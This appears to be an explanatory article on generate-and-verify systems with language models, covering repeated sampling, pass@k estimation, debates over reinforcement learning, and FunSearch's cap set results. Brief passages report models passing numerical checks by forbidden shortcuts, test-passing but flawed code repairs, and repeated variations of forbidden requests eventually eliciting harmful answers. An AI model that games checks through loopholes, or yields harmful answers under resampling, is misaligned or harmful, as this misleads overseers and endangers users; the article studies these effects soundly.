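# Generate-and-verify systems: discoveries drawn from rare language model successes

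## How sampling many answers and checking them works

A generate-and-verify system asks a language model for many candidate answers to a problem and keeps those that an automatic check accepts or scores highly. Most of the candidates are useless, but the system works because the check discards them with little effort and a single good candidate can be enough. Since 2023, systems of this kind have produced new mathematical constructions and faster algorithms. Google DeepMind built two of the best known, FunSearch and its successor AlphaEvolve. The paper *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) reports that FunSearch drew millions of answers from its language model, while thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve.

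### Samples

A language model is a program that has learned from a large body of text to predict how a text continues. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. Token i then gets probability exp(z_i/T) divided by the sum of exp(z_j/T) over all tokens j, where T is a setting called the temperature. The computer draws one token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the text ends. The finished output is one sample.

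The user chooses the temperature, T. When T is near zero, the draw almost always selects the highest-scoring token, so repeated runs are nearly identical. At higher temperatures, less likely tokens are drawn more often, so samples vary more. Early differences matter a lot because all later tokens depend on them. For example, a program that starts by laying out a grid will continue differently from one that starts with a ring.

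Repeated sampling means drawing many samples from the same prompt, with no feedback from one to the next. The single-sample success rate, p, is the probability that one sample solves the problem. It equals the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that would count as a solution. Researchers can't compute this sum directly, so they estimate p as the fraction of samples that are correct.

### Finding a packing and checking one

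A small geometry problem shows why checking an answer can take so much less computation than finding one. The problem is to place 26 circles of any sizes in a square with sides of length 1, so that no two overlap and the sum of their radii is as large as possible. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026) write out the conditions in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*. Circle i, with centre (x_i, y_i) and radius r_i, lies inside the square if x_i and y_i are both between r_i and 1 − r_i. Circles i and j do not overlap if the distance between their centres is at least r_i + r_j.

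Checking a proposed packing therefore takes 104 comparisons with the walls (26 circles, four sides), 325 comparisons between pairs of circles, and adding up the radii, which a laptop does almost instantly. Finding a good packing is harder because it means choosing 78 numbers at once, and enlarging one circle leaves less room for its neighbours. The best known sum was 2.634 until AlphaEvolve reached 2.63586276, and a later system, ShinkaEvolve, reached 2.635983283, according to the record history in *ThetaEvolve* (2025). A computer can quickly confirm that a packing is valid and beats the record, but proving that it is the best possible is much harder. Berthold and colleagues note that such proofs exist only for trivial cases.

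The model usually writes a program that produces the 78 numbers instead of writing them down directly. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) reprints a simple program that serves as a starting point for searches. It places eight circles in a ring and sixteen more in an outer ring, then first gives each circle the largest radius that the walls allow. Wherever two circles would overlap, it multiplies both radii by the distance between the centres divided by the sum of the radii, so that the circles just touch. The prompt can be just as simple. One in *CodeEvolve* (2025) states the two conditions and gives the model a sum to beat, 2.6358627564136983.

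Many problems seem to have solutions that can be hard to find but quick to check, such as timetables, delivery routes and proofs. The general question, P versus NP, is whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve (Maier, 2026, *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet*). Most researchers believe the answer is no, but nobody has proved it. In late November 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic analogue, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson gave that answer a 96% probability (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*). A generate-and-verify system only requires a problem whose solutions people can currently check quickly but have no quick method of finding, so it doesn't depend on a proof that P and NP differ.

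### Three kinds of evaluator

The program that tests a candidate is the evaluator; "verifier" means the same. What it returns determines what kind of search is possible.

Some evaluators return only yes or no. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof if every step follows from the rules and rejects it otherwise. Software tests work the same way. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, built a benchmark of 113 mostly unsolved problems around what they call the generator-verifier gap, and some of its problems have pass/fail checks. One of these concerns Latin squares of order 10, which are ten-by-ten grids in which each of ten symbols appears once in every row and column. Two such squares are orthogonal if laying one over the other yields each of the 100 ordered pairs of symbols exactly once. Wang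 and colleagues list it as an open question whether three such squares can all be orthogonal to one another. A short program could check any proposed trio, but a rejection wouldn't show how close the trio came.

A graded evaluator returns a number. For the circles, it rejects invalid packings and returns the sum of the radii for the rest. In AlphaEvolve, the user writes this function, and higher scores are better by convention. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), an account of AlphaEvolve's use on mathematical problems, calls it the fitness function, a term from biology. Small choices in the function matter because a search can drift towards answers that it wrongly accepts. When checking a packing, the evaluator in OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, allows violations of up to one millionth, while AlphaEvolve's allows no overlap.

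When no program can check for what people want, a human or another model has to judge the answers. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as a program's simplicity. Wang and colleagues needed a judge for problems that ask for an exact formula, because a candidate can match the right number to twenty digits by a forbidden method, such as computing it numerically. Their model-based judge flagged 50 answers from one version of GPT-5.6 Sol that had passed the numerical comparison. They concede that the judge may sometimes accept a subtle loophole or reject an unusual but legitimate answer.

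Such errors by the judge matter more when good answers are rare. Suppose that one sample in a thousand is right and the judge wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred. Among a thousand samples, about ten bad answers pass along with the single good one. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes coverage, the share of problems for which at least one sample is correct, from precision, the ability to identify the correct sample. A proof checker identifies correct samples automatically. On mathematical word problems without an automatic check, the paper found that choosing the most common answer, or the one a scoring model rated highest, improved little after roughly a hundred samples.

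### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose each sample succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and the evaluator makes no mistakes. One sample fails with probability 1 − p, and k samples all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success in k tries is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the first success takes an average of E = 1/p tries. This is because the search always makes a first try, and with probability 1 − p that try fails and E more are needed on average, so E = 1 + (1 − p)E. If generating a sample takes c units of compute and checking it takes v, each success takes an average of (c + v)/p units.

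If each sample has a probability p = 0.001 of success and costs 10 cents, and checking it costs almost nothing, a success takes 1,000 tries and costs $100 on average. Ten cents is a realistic price. In 2024, Brown and colleagues paid between 0.7 and 17 cents per attempt, depending on the model, to have models repair faults in real software.

| Samples | Chance of at least one success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
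| 1 | 0.1% | $0.10 |
| 100 | 9.5% | $10 |
| 693 | 50% | $69.30 |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | $100 |
| 3,000 | 95.0% | $300 |
| 4,603 | 99% | $460.30 |

The number of samples needed for a success varies widely around the average. At p = 0.001, more than a third of all runs of 1,000 samples find nothing, while half of all searches succeed by sample 693. If checks are free, a model that succeeds a tenth as often as another at a tenth of the price costs the same per success, so the two are interchangeable despite their different single-sample scores. This no longer holds when checks are expensive. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating one AlphaEvolve candidate. At p = 0.001, that would average 100,000 hours per success, and cheaper samples would barely reduce the total cost.

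Benchmarks usually report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Pass@1 is the average single-sample success rate. To estimate pass@k, Brown and colleagues draw N samples for each problem, count the correct ones, C, and compute 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k). The fraction is the share of possible sets of k samples, drawn from the N, that contain no correct one. They then average the result over the problems.

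The formula for a single problem can give the wrong result when p is an average across many problems. Suppose a model has a pass@1 of 0.1% on a set of 1,000 problems. If p = 0.001 for every problem, 1,000 samples on each will solve about 632 of them. But the pass@1 is also 0.1% if the model always solves one problem and has no chance at the other 999, and in that case it will solve only one problem no matter how many samples are drawn.

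### What a graded score adds

Repeated sampling works only if a single sample contains the whole solution. With an evaluator that gives graded scores, a system can keep a partial success and build on it, which is called evolutionary search. In each round of AlphaEvolve, the system picks an earlier program from its database and puts it into a prompt along with other earlier programs and their scores. The model proposes an edit, the system applies it, and the evaluator runs and scores the new program. The system then adds the program to the database, where a high score makes it a likely starting point for later rounds.

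Keeping each improvement as it appears can enormously reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a result needs 15 successive improvements, each with a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in a given sample. (AlphaEvolve's path to one faster method of matrix multiplication took 15 mutations; the 1 in 100 is just a round number.) The chance that all 15 appear in a single run with no selection along the way is (1/100)^15, or 10^-30. At a billion runs a second, the expected wait is about 30 trillion years. If the system keeps each improvement, each takes 100 samples on average, for a total of 1,500. At 10 cents a sample, that costs $150. The total typically varies by a few hundred samples either way. In general, m improvements with chance q each take about (1/q)^m runs without selection, but only about m/q samples if the system uses a score to identify and keep each improvement.

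This calculation assumes that each of the 15 improvements raises the score when it arrives. Packings show how that can fail. For 29 circles, *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) lists three arrangements, with sums of 2.84267, 2.83688 and 2.83418, that are each local optima, meaning that no small shift of the circles improves them. Many random starts ended at 2.83688. A search that makes only small changes and keeps only improvements will stay there. To do better, it has to make a large jump or accept a worse packing for a while. With a pass/fail evaluator, there are no intermediate scores to guide the search unless somebody devises a score for near misses, and that score may not lead to a solution.

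The other assumption is that the chance of finding the next improvement does not fall sharply as the search goes on. Later improvements are often harder to find. If the chance starts at 1 in 100 and halves with every step, the expected total for 15 steps is 3,276,700 samples instead of 1,500, and about half of those samples go into the last step. If the chance reaches zero at any step, the search stops there, whatever the budget.

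For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected 121 runs of evolutionary coding agents, each lasting 100 rounds. On the mathematical tasks, the path from the starting program to the best one had a median length of only six steps, and most rounds went into branches that did not lead to the best program. Short paths to improvement therefore exist on these tasks. To test whether the steps were just lucky, the researchers took 36 moments when a run had reached a new best score and gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The replays almost never produced the same program, but a typical one reached 76% of the original score. This is some evidence that the steps were within the model's ordinary range, but it doesn't show how likely the model is to repeat a step, because a program at 76% may well be worse than the one the search already had.

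A graded search can also take far fewer than 1,500 samples. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* used only 150 to find its record packing of 26 circles. But the winning program was itself a search procedure, which started from a spiral and then adjusted the circles with standard optimisation methods. The sample count therefore excludes much of the searching, which happened while that program ran.

### Weak or strong?

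In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the best model solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%, with one attempt at each. The 100 unsolved problems could include some that the model would solve once in 1,000 attempts on average (p = 0.001) and others that it would never solve (p = 0), and a single failure barely helps to distinguish them. It would take about 3,000 failures in a row on the same problem before p = 0.001 began to look implausible.

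Success after many samples also leaves it unclear whether the model is weak or strong. Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every possible text some probability above zero will solve everything if the samples are unlimited. Finding an answer therefore proves little about the model unless we also know how many samples the system took and what else helped. A model with p = 0.001 produces an average of 999 useless answers for every good one, so by its single-sample score it can barely do the task. With a reliable check and a $100 budget, the same model can be expected to deliver the solution.

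## Repeated sampling on coding and mathematics benchmarks

Programming contests were an early test of what very large numbers of samples can achieve, because a computer can check a program by running it. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, describe a DeepMind system that used language models to write up to a million programs for each contest problem. Half were in Python and half in C++, and the prompts included randomly chosen topics and difficulty ratings to keep the programs varied. AlphaCode then ran every program on the few example tests in the problem statement and discarded the ones that failed, about 99% of the total.

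Tens of thousands of programs could remain, but Li and colleagues allowed only ten submissions per problem. AlphaCode ran the remaining programs on extra inputs, grouped those that produced the same outputs, and submitted one program from each of the largest groups. Correct programs tend to form large groups because they behave alike, whereas wrong ones can fail in many ways. With 1,000 samples per problem, the system solved 21.0% of its validation problems. This rose to 26.2% with 10,000 samples, 31.8% with 100,000 and 34.2% with a million. In ten simulated contests, it finished on average in the top 54.3% of participants.

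### Large Language Monkeys

In 2024, Brown and colleagues tested plain repeated sampling on a wider range of models and tasks. The tasks were mathematical word problems from GSM8K (grade-school level) and MATH (harder), formal proofs, AlphaCode's contest problems (CodeContests), and reported faults in real open-source software (SWE-bench Lite). On SWE-bench Lite, each sample is a whole session in which the model looks through the code and edits a file, and the software's own tests then check the result. These sessions are expensive, so the researchers drew only 250 per fault, compared with 10,000 samples per problem on the other benchmarks.

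| Task | Model | Samples | Solved with one sample | Solved with all samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct | 250 | 15.9% | 56% |
| MATH | Pythia-160M | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% |
| CodeContests | Gemma-2B | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% |
| CodeContests | All eight Pythia models | 10,000 | 0% | 0% |

With 250 attempts per issue, a much weaker model solved more of SWE-bench Lite than the best system at the time, which solved 43% with one attempt per issue. With five attempts per issue, the weaker model solved 29.6% for a total of $10.80, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% with single attempts for $51.

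The 56% figure applies only if whoever runs the search can use the benchmark's own tests to pick out the working repair. For 11.3% of the faults, those tests gave inconsistent results on the same repair, although leaving these faults out changed little. On MATH, a sample counts as correct if its final answer is right, so lucky guesses may account for some of the 57% from Pythia-160M, a tiny model. More samples don't always help, as the Pythia models' zeros on CodeContests show. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia's training data contained too little code.

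Scores have since risen so much that the 2024 results are mainly of historical interest. Developers now usually report SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of faults that OpenAI released in August 2024 to weed out impossible tasks. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page lists a top score of 97.0% on September 1, 2026, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models. Part of that score may reflect memorization, since OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) reports that the benchmark leaked into training data. It also reports flawed tests. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) then estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are also broken.

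A repair can also pass the tests without being good enough to merge. The evaluation group METR (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing repairs that agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 wrote for SWE-bench Verified. Repeated attempts could still help on harder benchmarks. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Pigott (2026) ran seven leading models five times each on 100 tasks chosen to be difficult for such models. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five runs.

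### Estimating coverage from a limited number of samples

Estimating pass@k by substituting the fraction of correct samples, C/N, for the success rate p in 1 − (1 − p)^k gives too low a number on average. Suppose a problem has p = 0.1 and a researcher draws ten samples to estimate pass@10. The true value is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%. But the estimate is zero in the 35% of cases where none of the ten samples is correct, and lucky draws can't push it above 100%, so it averages only 49%.

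Brown and colleagues' formula, 1 − (N − C choose k)/(N choose k), removes this bias by averaging over all possible sets of k samples. Each set is a fair draw, so the estimates average out to the true value. With ten samples and k = 10, there is only one possible set, so the estimate is 100% if any sample is correct and zero otherwise. At least one sample is correct 65% of the time, so the estimates average 65%.

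The formula works only up to k = N, and no other method can recover the information that further samples would have provided. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) gives the example of one problem with p = 0.001 and another with p = 0.00001. Both will usually show no success in 256 samples, but 4,096 samples would solve the first about 98% of the time and the second only 4%.

Brown and colleagues found that coverage, c, often follows the curve

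c ≈ exp(−a·k^−b),

where a and b are positive constants for a given model and task. A curve through the two SWE-bench Lite results in the table has a = 1.84 and b = 0.21. It predicts 27% at five samples, close to the measured 29.6%. Extended far beyond the data, it would reach 90% only after about 900,000 attempts per fault, at a cost of more than $6,000 each. Such extrapolations are shaky, and some of the measured curves fit poorly, most clearly that of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on formal proofs.

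For models in the same family, the curves have much the same shape when the number of samples is plotted on a logarithmic scale, but they are shifted sideways. A weaker model therefore seems to need some fixed multiple of the samples to match a stronger one in its family.

### Same score, different spread

Suppose one model always solves the same 10% of problems and never solves the rest, while another has a 10% chance of solving each problem on each attempt. Both score 10% on average with one sample per problem. With 100 samples per problem, the first still solves 10%, while the second is expected to solve 1 − 0.9^100, or 99.997%. The table also includes a model whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 20%, averaging 10%.

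| Samples per problem | All-or-nothing model | One-in-ten model | Evenly spread model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65.1% | 58.4% |
| 100 | 10% | 99.997% | 95.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 100% | 99.5% |

Two samples per problem are enough to tell the all-or-nothing model from the one-in-ten model. On 1,000 problems, the all-or-nothing model succeeds twice on 100 of them and fails twice on the rest. The one-in-ten model succeeds twice on about 10 problems and exactly once on about 180.

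Real models fall in between. Brown and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct 128 grade-school problems. Its success rate was above 75% on 84 of them, between 25% and 75% on 29, between 10% and 25% on 10, and below 10% on 5.

### Why coverage follows a power law

The fitted curve poses a puzzle. For a single problem, the chance that every sample fails is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks by the same factor with each additional sample. This is exponential improvement, and it is fast. At p = 0.1, the chance of failure is 35% after 10 samples and 0.003% after 100. But the fitted curve is a power law, which is much slower: each tenfold increase in samples divides −log c by the same number, 10^b. (When coverage is high, −log c is nearly equal to the share of problems still unsolved.)

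Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slow fall in the average unsolved share to the spread of success rates across problems. Easy problems are solved quickly, so after many samples almost all the unsolved problems have tiny success rates. For example, in the table's evenly spread model, the unsolved share falls from about 5% at 100 samples to 0.5% at 1,000, a tenfold drop for a tenfold increase in samples, so b = 1.

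The general derivation is short, and *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets it out. Let f(p) describe how common each success rate is among the problems. The share unsolved after k samples is the integral of (1 − p)^k f(p) over p. For large k, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), which is almost zero unless p is around 1/k or smaller. Only the shape of f near zero therefore matters. If f(p) is close to C·p^(b−1) there, substituting z = kp gives

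unsolved share ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^−b,

where Γ(b), the gamma function, is just a constant for a given b. A small b means that many problems have success rates close to zero, so coverage rises slowly. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse: under mild assumptions, a power law in the average can only come from a spread with this shape near zero.

"How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?" tests the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data and on attempts to make models give harmful answers by sending many variations of a forbidden request. As expected, the failure rate on each problem or request fell exponentially with more attempts, and the averages mostly followed power laws. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Average success against it rose faster than any power law because every request eventually succeeded, so there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average.

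A slowly rising curve therefore means that the remaining problems vary in difficulty for the model. It doesn't show that extra samples are becoming less effective on any particular problem. If the model's success rate on some of the remaining problems is exactly zero, coverage will level off below 100%.

### Choosing an answer without a reliable check

Without an automatic check, majority votes and learned scoring models soon stop improving as samples are added, while coverage keeps rising. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues also tested a vote weighted by the scoring model's ratings, but their best selection method improved only from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

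Drawing more samples doesn't help a majority vote when a wrong answer is more common than the right one. If the right answer appears in 5% of samples and a particular wrong answer in 20%, more samples only make the wrong answer more certain to win. A scoring model could in principle pick out the rare correct answer, but it would have to recognise good reasoning reliably.

Solutions that reach the correct answer often contain recognisably sound reasoning. Brown and colleagues read 105 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's solutions to grade-school problems that had reached the official answer, and more than 90% were sound. Even on problems with a success rate below 10%, 11 of 15 solutions were sound. Three of the other four were for one problem whose official answer was wrong. The larger Llama-3-70B-Instruct never gave that wrong answer in 10,000 samples, so it was scored as failing the problem.

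Software tests are more reliable than votes, but they still accept some wrong programs and reject some correct ones. Li and colleagues found that in earlier sets of programming problems, at least 30% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong. They added tests to CodeContests and brought the rate down to 4%. Brown and colleagues found that the CodeContests tests reject some correct programs on 35 of the 122 problems they examined. On these problems, a search has to find a correct program that also happens to produce the particular output the tests expect.

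### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

Developers also use automatic checks to train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model answers each training problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This usually raises the model's success rate on a single attempt. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether it also enables models to solve problems they couldn't solve before, or only makes them succeed more often on problems they could already sometimes solve.

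*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained with reinforcement learning to the base models they started from. The trained models did better with one sample, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 samples. In one training run, single-sample success on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

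Yue and colleagues concluded that the training only makes existing successes more frequent. On the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, the base model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for 29 grade-school problems that a small model got right only after training. Its base model solved all 29 within 64 samples. Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's written solutions, did expand the range of problems a model could solve. The distilled model outperformed its base model at every number of samples they drew.

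Generate-and-verify systems rely on many samples to find a rare correct answer. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that training may have erased that answer, so the model with the better single-sample score can be the worse choice for these systems.

### Lucky guesses

The base models' lead at large numbers of samples might come from lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers, so a model can reach the correct one through bad reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) therefore counted a sample as correct only if its answer was right and a judge model approved its reasoning. By this measure, called CoT-Pass@K, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every number of samples up to 1,024. It had no such advantage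 on Minerva.

The argument depends on the judge, which Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026) found to be poor at detecting errors in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*. They changed one number in the middle of each of 720 correct solutions and left the final answers unchanged. Wen and colleagues' judge accepted 92% of the altered solutions and 90% of the originals. Two larger judges were no better at detecting the change.

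This removes much of the support for Wen and colleagues' conclusion, but it doesn't show that base models rarely guess. Yue and colleagues have better evidence on that. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and 5 of 6 AIME problems. These samples are small, but the base models also overtook the trained ones on programming tasks, where guessing a program that passes every test is nearly impossible.

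### The replies of 2026

Yang questioned whether the crossovers were real. Curves estimated from the same samples can cross by chance, and a limit on answer length can distort the comparison because base models tend to reach it more often. Of nine public trained models tested at the usual limits, only one showed a statistically supported crossover, and it was no longer supported after correcting for the number of models tested. By this standard, small drops such as the fall in pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633 in *What Broke & Why* (2026) are weak evidence on their own.

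Yang then tested four models on 1,060 new problems with a much longer limit. The two small models fell behind their base model somewhere between 11 and 63 samples, but the two larger ones did not. Training raised the small models' scores by 8 and 11 percentage points with one sample and lowered them by about 2 points with 128. The loss came from a few problems on which training had made a wrong answer dominant. Each small model never solved 33 problems that its base model had solved at least once, and when those problems were excluded, the small models no longer fell behind. In one case, the base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 samples. After training, the model solved one of them in 105 samples and the other in none.

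The training can destroy rare successes, but it also improved results on most of the hard problems. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, attribute the losses to training too long on problems the model can already solve. If a model gets at least one of eight training samples right, 256 samples would almost certainly include a success. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but still narrows the range of answers. In their run, the last 15 of 20 passes through the training data raised pass@1 from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%.

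When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight samples, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports more consistent gains in pass@256 than with standard training, after a stronger model helped with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability. The decline that Yue and colleagues measured is therefore not inevitable. It is less clear whether the gains are new abilities, because a problem with a success probability of p = 0.001 per sample has a 77% chance of showing no success in 256 samples. Some of the problems that seemed to become solvable may have been solvable before training.

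The distinction also matters less when a solution has many steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing every step falls exponentially with the number of steps. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time, it succeeds about once in a million samples. If training raises the success rate of each step to 90%, it succeeds 12% of the time. Anyone who drew 1,000 samples before and after training would almost certainly see the problem go from unsolvable to solvable, even though in principle training only made an existing success more frequent.

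## FunSearch and the cap set problem

The benchmark problems in the last section already had known answers. In December 2023, *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues at Google DeepMind and in academia, showed that a search built around a language model could also improve on the best known answers to open problems. Their system, FunSearch, uses evolutionary search, and its most widely known result concerns the cap set problem.

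### Points without a line

A cap set is a set of points that contains no complete line. In a three-by-three grid, for example, each of the nine points has two coordinates from 0 to 2, and three different points form a line if their values in each coordinate sum to a multiple of 3. The grid has 12 lines, including the rows, the columns, and lines that leave the grid on one side and re-enter on the other, such as (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0).

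The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set. Any two points lie on exactly one line, so each pair in the set rules out the third point on that line. The six pairs here rule out all five remaining points, so the set can't grow. No cap set on this grid has more than four points.

The same definition works with n coordinates. With four, the 81 points correspond to the cards of the game SET, and at most 20 cards can lie on the table without containing a set. Mathematicians know the exact maximum only up to six dimensions. *Large caps in $\mathbb{F}_3^9$ and $\mathbb{F}_3^{11}$* (Holden, 2026) lists the best known sizes for higher dimensions.

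| Dimensions | Points | Lines | Best cap set before FunSearch | Best in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 81 | 1,080 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 | 729 | 88,452 | 112 | 112 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 7,173,360 | 496 | 512 |
| 9 | 19,683 | 64,566,801 | 1,082 | 1,104 |

Trying every possibility is infeasible because there are about 10^779 ways to choose 512 points in eight dimensions, according to an estimate in *X-evolve* (Zhai, Wei and colleagues, 2025).

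Mathematicians also study how fast the maximum grows with the dimension. If c_n is the size of the largest cap set in n dimensions, the capacity C is the limit of the nth root of c_n as n increases. Any cap set with s points in n dimensions gives a lower bound of s^(1/n) on C, because copies of it combine into cap sets in 2n, 3n and more dimensions. The 2^n points whose coordinates are all 0 or 1 always form a cap set, so C is at least 2. A 2017 proof showed that C is at most 2.756. The best lower bound before FunSearch was 2.2180.

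### How FunSearch works

A person writes most of the program as a fixed skeleton, and the language model rewrites only a short function, `priority`, which assigns a number to each of the 3^n points. The skeleton sorts the points by this number, then goes down the list and adds to the set every point that doesn't complete a line with two points already in it. The result is a valid cap set whatever numbers `priority` returns, and the score is its size.

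At first the function returns 0 for every point, and the skeleton breaks ties by taking the points in dictionary order. On the three-by-three grid, this produces the four-point set above. In n dimensions, it produces the 2^n points that contain no 2. Any point with a 2 is excluded because it completes a line with two earlier points, one with a 0 in place of every 2 and one with a 1. In eight dimensions, the search therefore starts from a cap set of 256 points.

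FunSearch builds each prompt from two earlier priority functions, named `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the lower-scoring one first. It then adds the opening line of `priority_v2`, and the model writes the rest of the function. The model was Codey, a version of Google's PaLM 2 specialised in code, with no extra training on the problem. It wrote four completions for each prompt.

In his review *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) complained that the model is never told what problem it is working on. This is slightly overstated, since the comment describing the function in the published skeleton mentions "the cap set". But the prompt omits the skeleton's other functions, so it contains nothing about how the program uses the priorities or computes the score.

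An evaluator runs each new program, with limits of 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory for the cap set problem. It discards programs that crash, run too long or produce invalid output. The others go into a database with their scores.

The database has ten separate populations, or islands. Both functions in a prompt come from the same island, and the new ones go back to it. Every four hours, FunSearch wipes the five islands whose best programs score lowest and restarts each with the best program from a randomly chosen surviving island.

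The islands preserve variety that the severe selection within each one would otherwise reduce. Within an island, FunSearch groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score. T starts at 0.1, falls towards zero over 30,000 programs and then returns to 0.1. If the score is the size of a cap set, a one-point lead makes a group at least e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely to be picked for the next prompt. Within a group, FunSearch favours shorter programs.

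### A cap set of 512 points

In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points, 16 more than the previous record. According to the supplementary information for *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, only 4 of 140 runs found a set that large. At that rate of one success per 35 runs, a 90% chance of finding one would require about 80 runs. With only four successes, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 7%. Romera-Paredes and colleagues say their results took on the order of a million samples. If each of the 140 runs used that many, there was one success per 35 million samples.

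The program also helped the researchers understand the set. The priority it gives a point depends heavily on whether the point has the same number in position i from the start and position i from the end. They used this pattern to work out by hand an explicit description of all 512 points, which resembles the 112-point set in six dimensions that Raymond Hill published in 1973.

The 512-point set didn't improve the capacity bound. The eighth root of 512 is 2.181, while Hill's set already gives 2.196.

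### Better capacity bounds from admissible sets

For the capacity, the team searched for admissible sets, which are recipes for combining small cap sets into enormous ones. An admissible set consists of strings of n digits, each 0, 1 or 2, that satisfy two conditions:

- Every string has exactly w nonzero digits, and no two strings have them in the same positions. There can therefore be at most (n choose w) strings.
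- For any three strings, there is a position where their digits are 0, 1 and 2, or where two digits are 0 and the third is not.

I(n,w) denotes a set that reaches the maximum size. Zhai and colleagues show that such a recipe with s strings produces a cap set with s·b₀^(n−w)·b₁^w points in 6mn dimensions, where b₀ = 12·m·112^(m−1), b₁ = 112^m, and m is a number such as 4, 5 or 7. For I(15,10), which has 3,003 strings, m = 5 gives a cap set in 450 dimensions. The 450th root of its size is 2.2195.

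FunSearch first found a full-size I(12,7) admissible set in three of five runs, which raised the bound to 2.2184. The researchers read the winning program and noticed that it treated the 12 positions as four groups of three, and that rotating the digits within any group left the set unchanged. Fewer than 1% of full-size I(12,7) sets have this symmetry, but all three successful runs had found one that does.

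The team then rewrote the skeleton to search only for symmetric sets. With 15 digits, this cuts the number of building blocks from 3^15, about 14.3 million, to 7^5, or 16,807. FunSearch found the full I(15,10) in two of five runs. It also found a set of 237,984 strings with n = 24 and w = 17. This set is about 69% of the maximum size and raised the bound to 2.2202. All 15 runs on these three targets beat the old bound of 2.2180.

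Finding I(15,10) took about two million programs. According to the supplement's estimate, such an experiment would take two days and cost $800 to $1,400 on Google Cloud, or less than a tenth of a cent per program. The estimate is for StarCoder, a smaller open model that never found the full set. If Codey's runs cost the same, a full set would cost $2,000 to $3,500 on average at its success rate of two in five.

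Davis obtained the figures for the best run from one of the researchers. The last column applies the formula above with m = 5.

| Model calls | Strings in the best set | Capacity bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,842 | 2.2171 |
| 840 | 2,535 | 2.2187 |
| 88,548 | 2,928 | 2.2194 |
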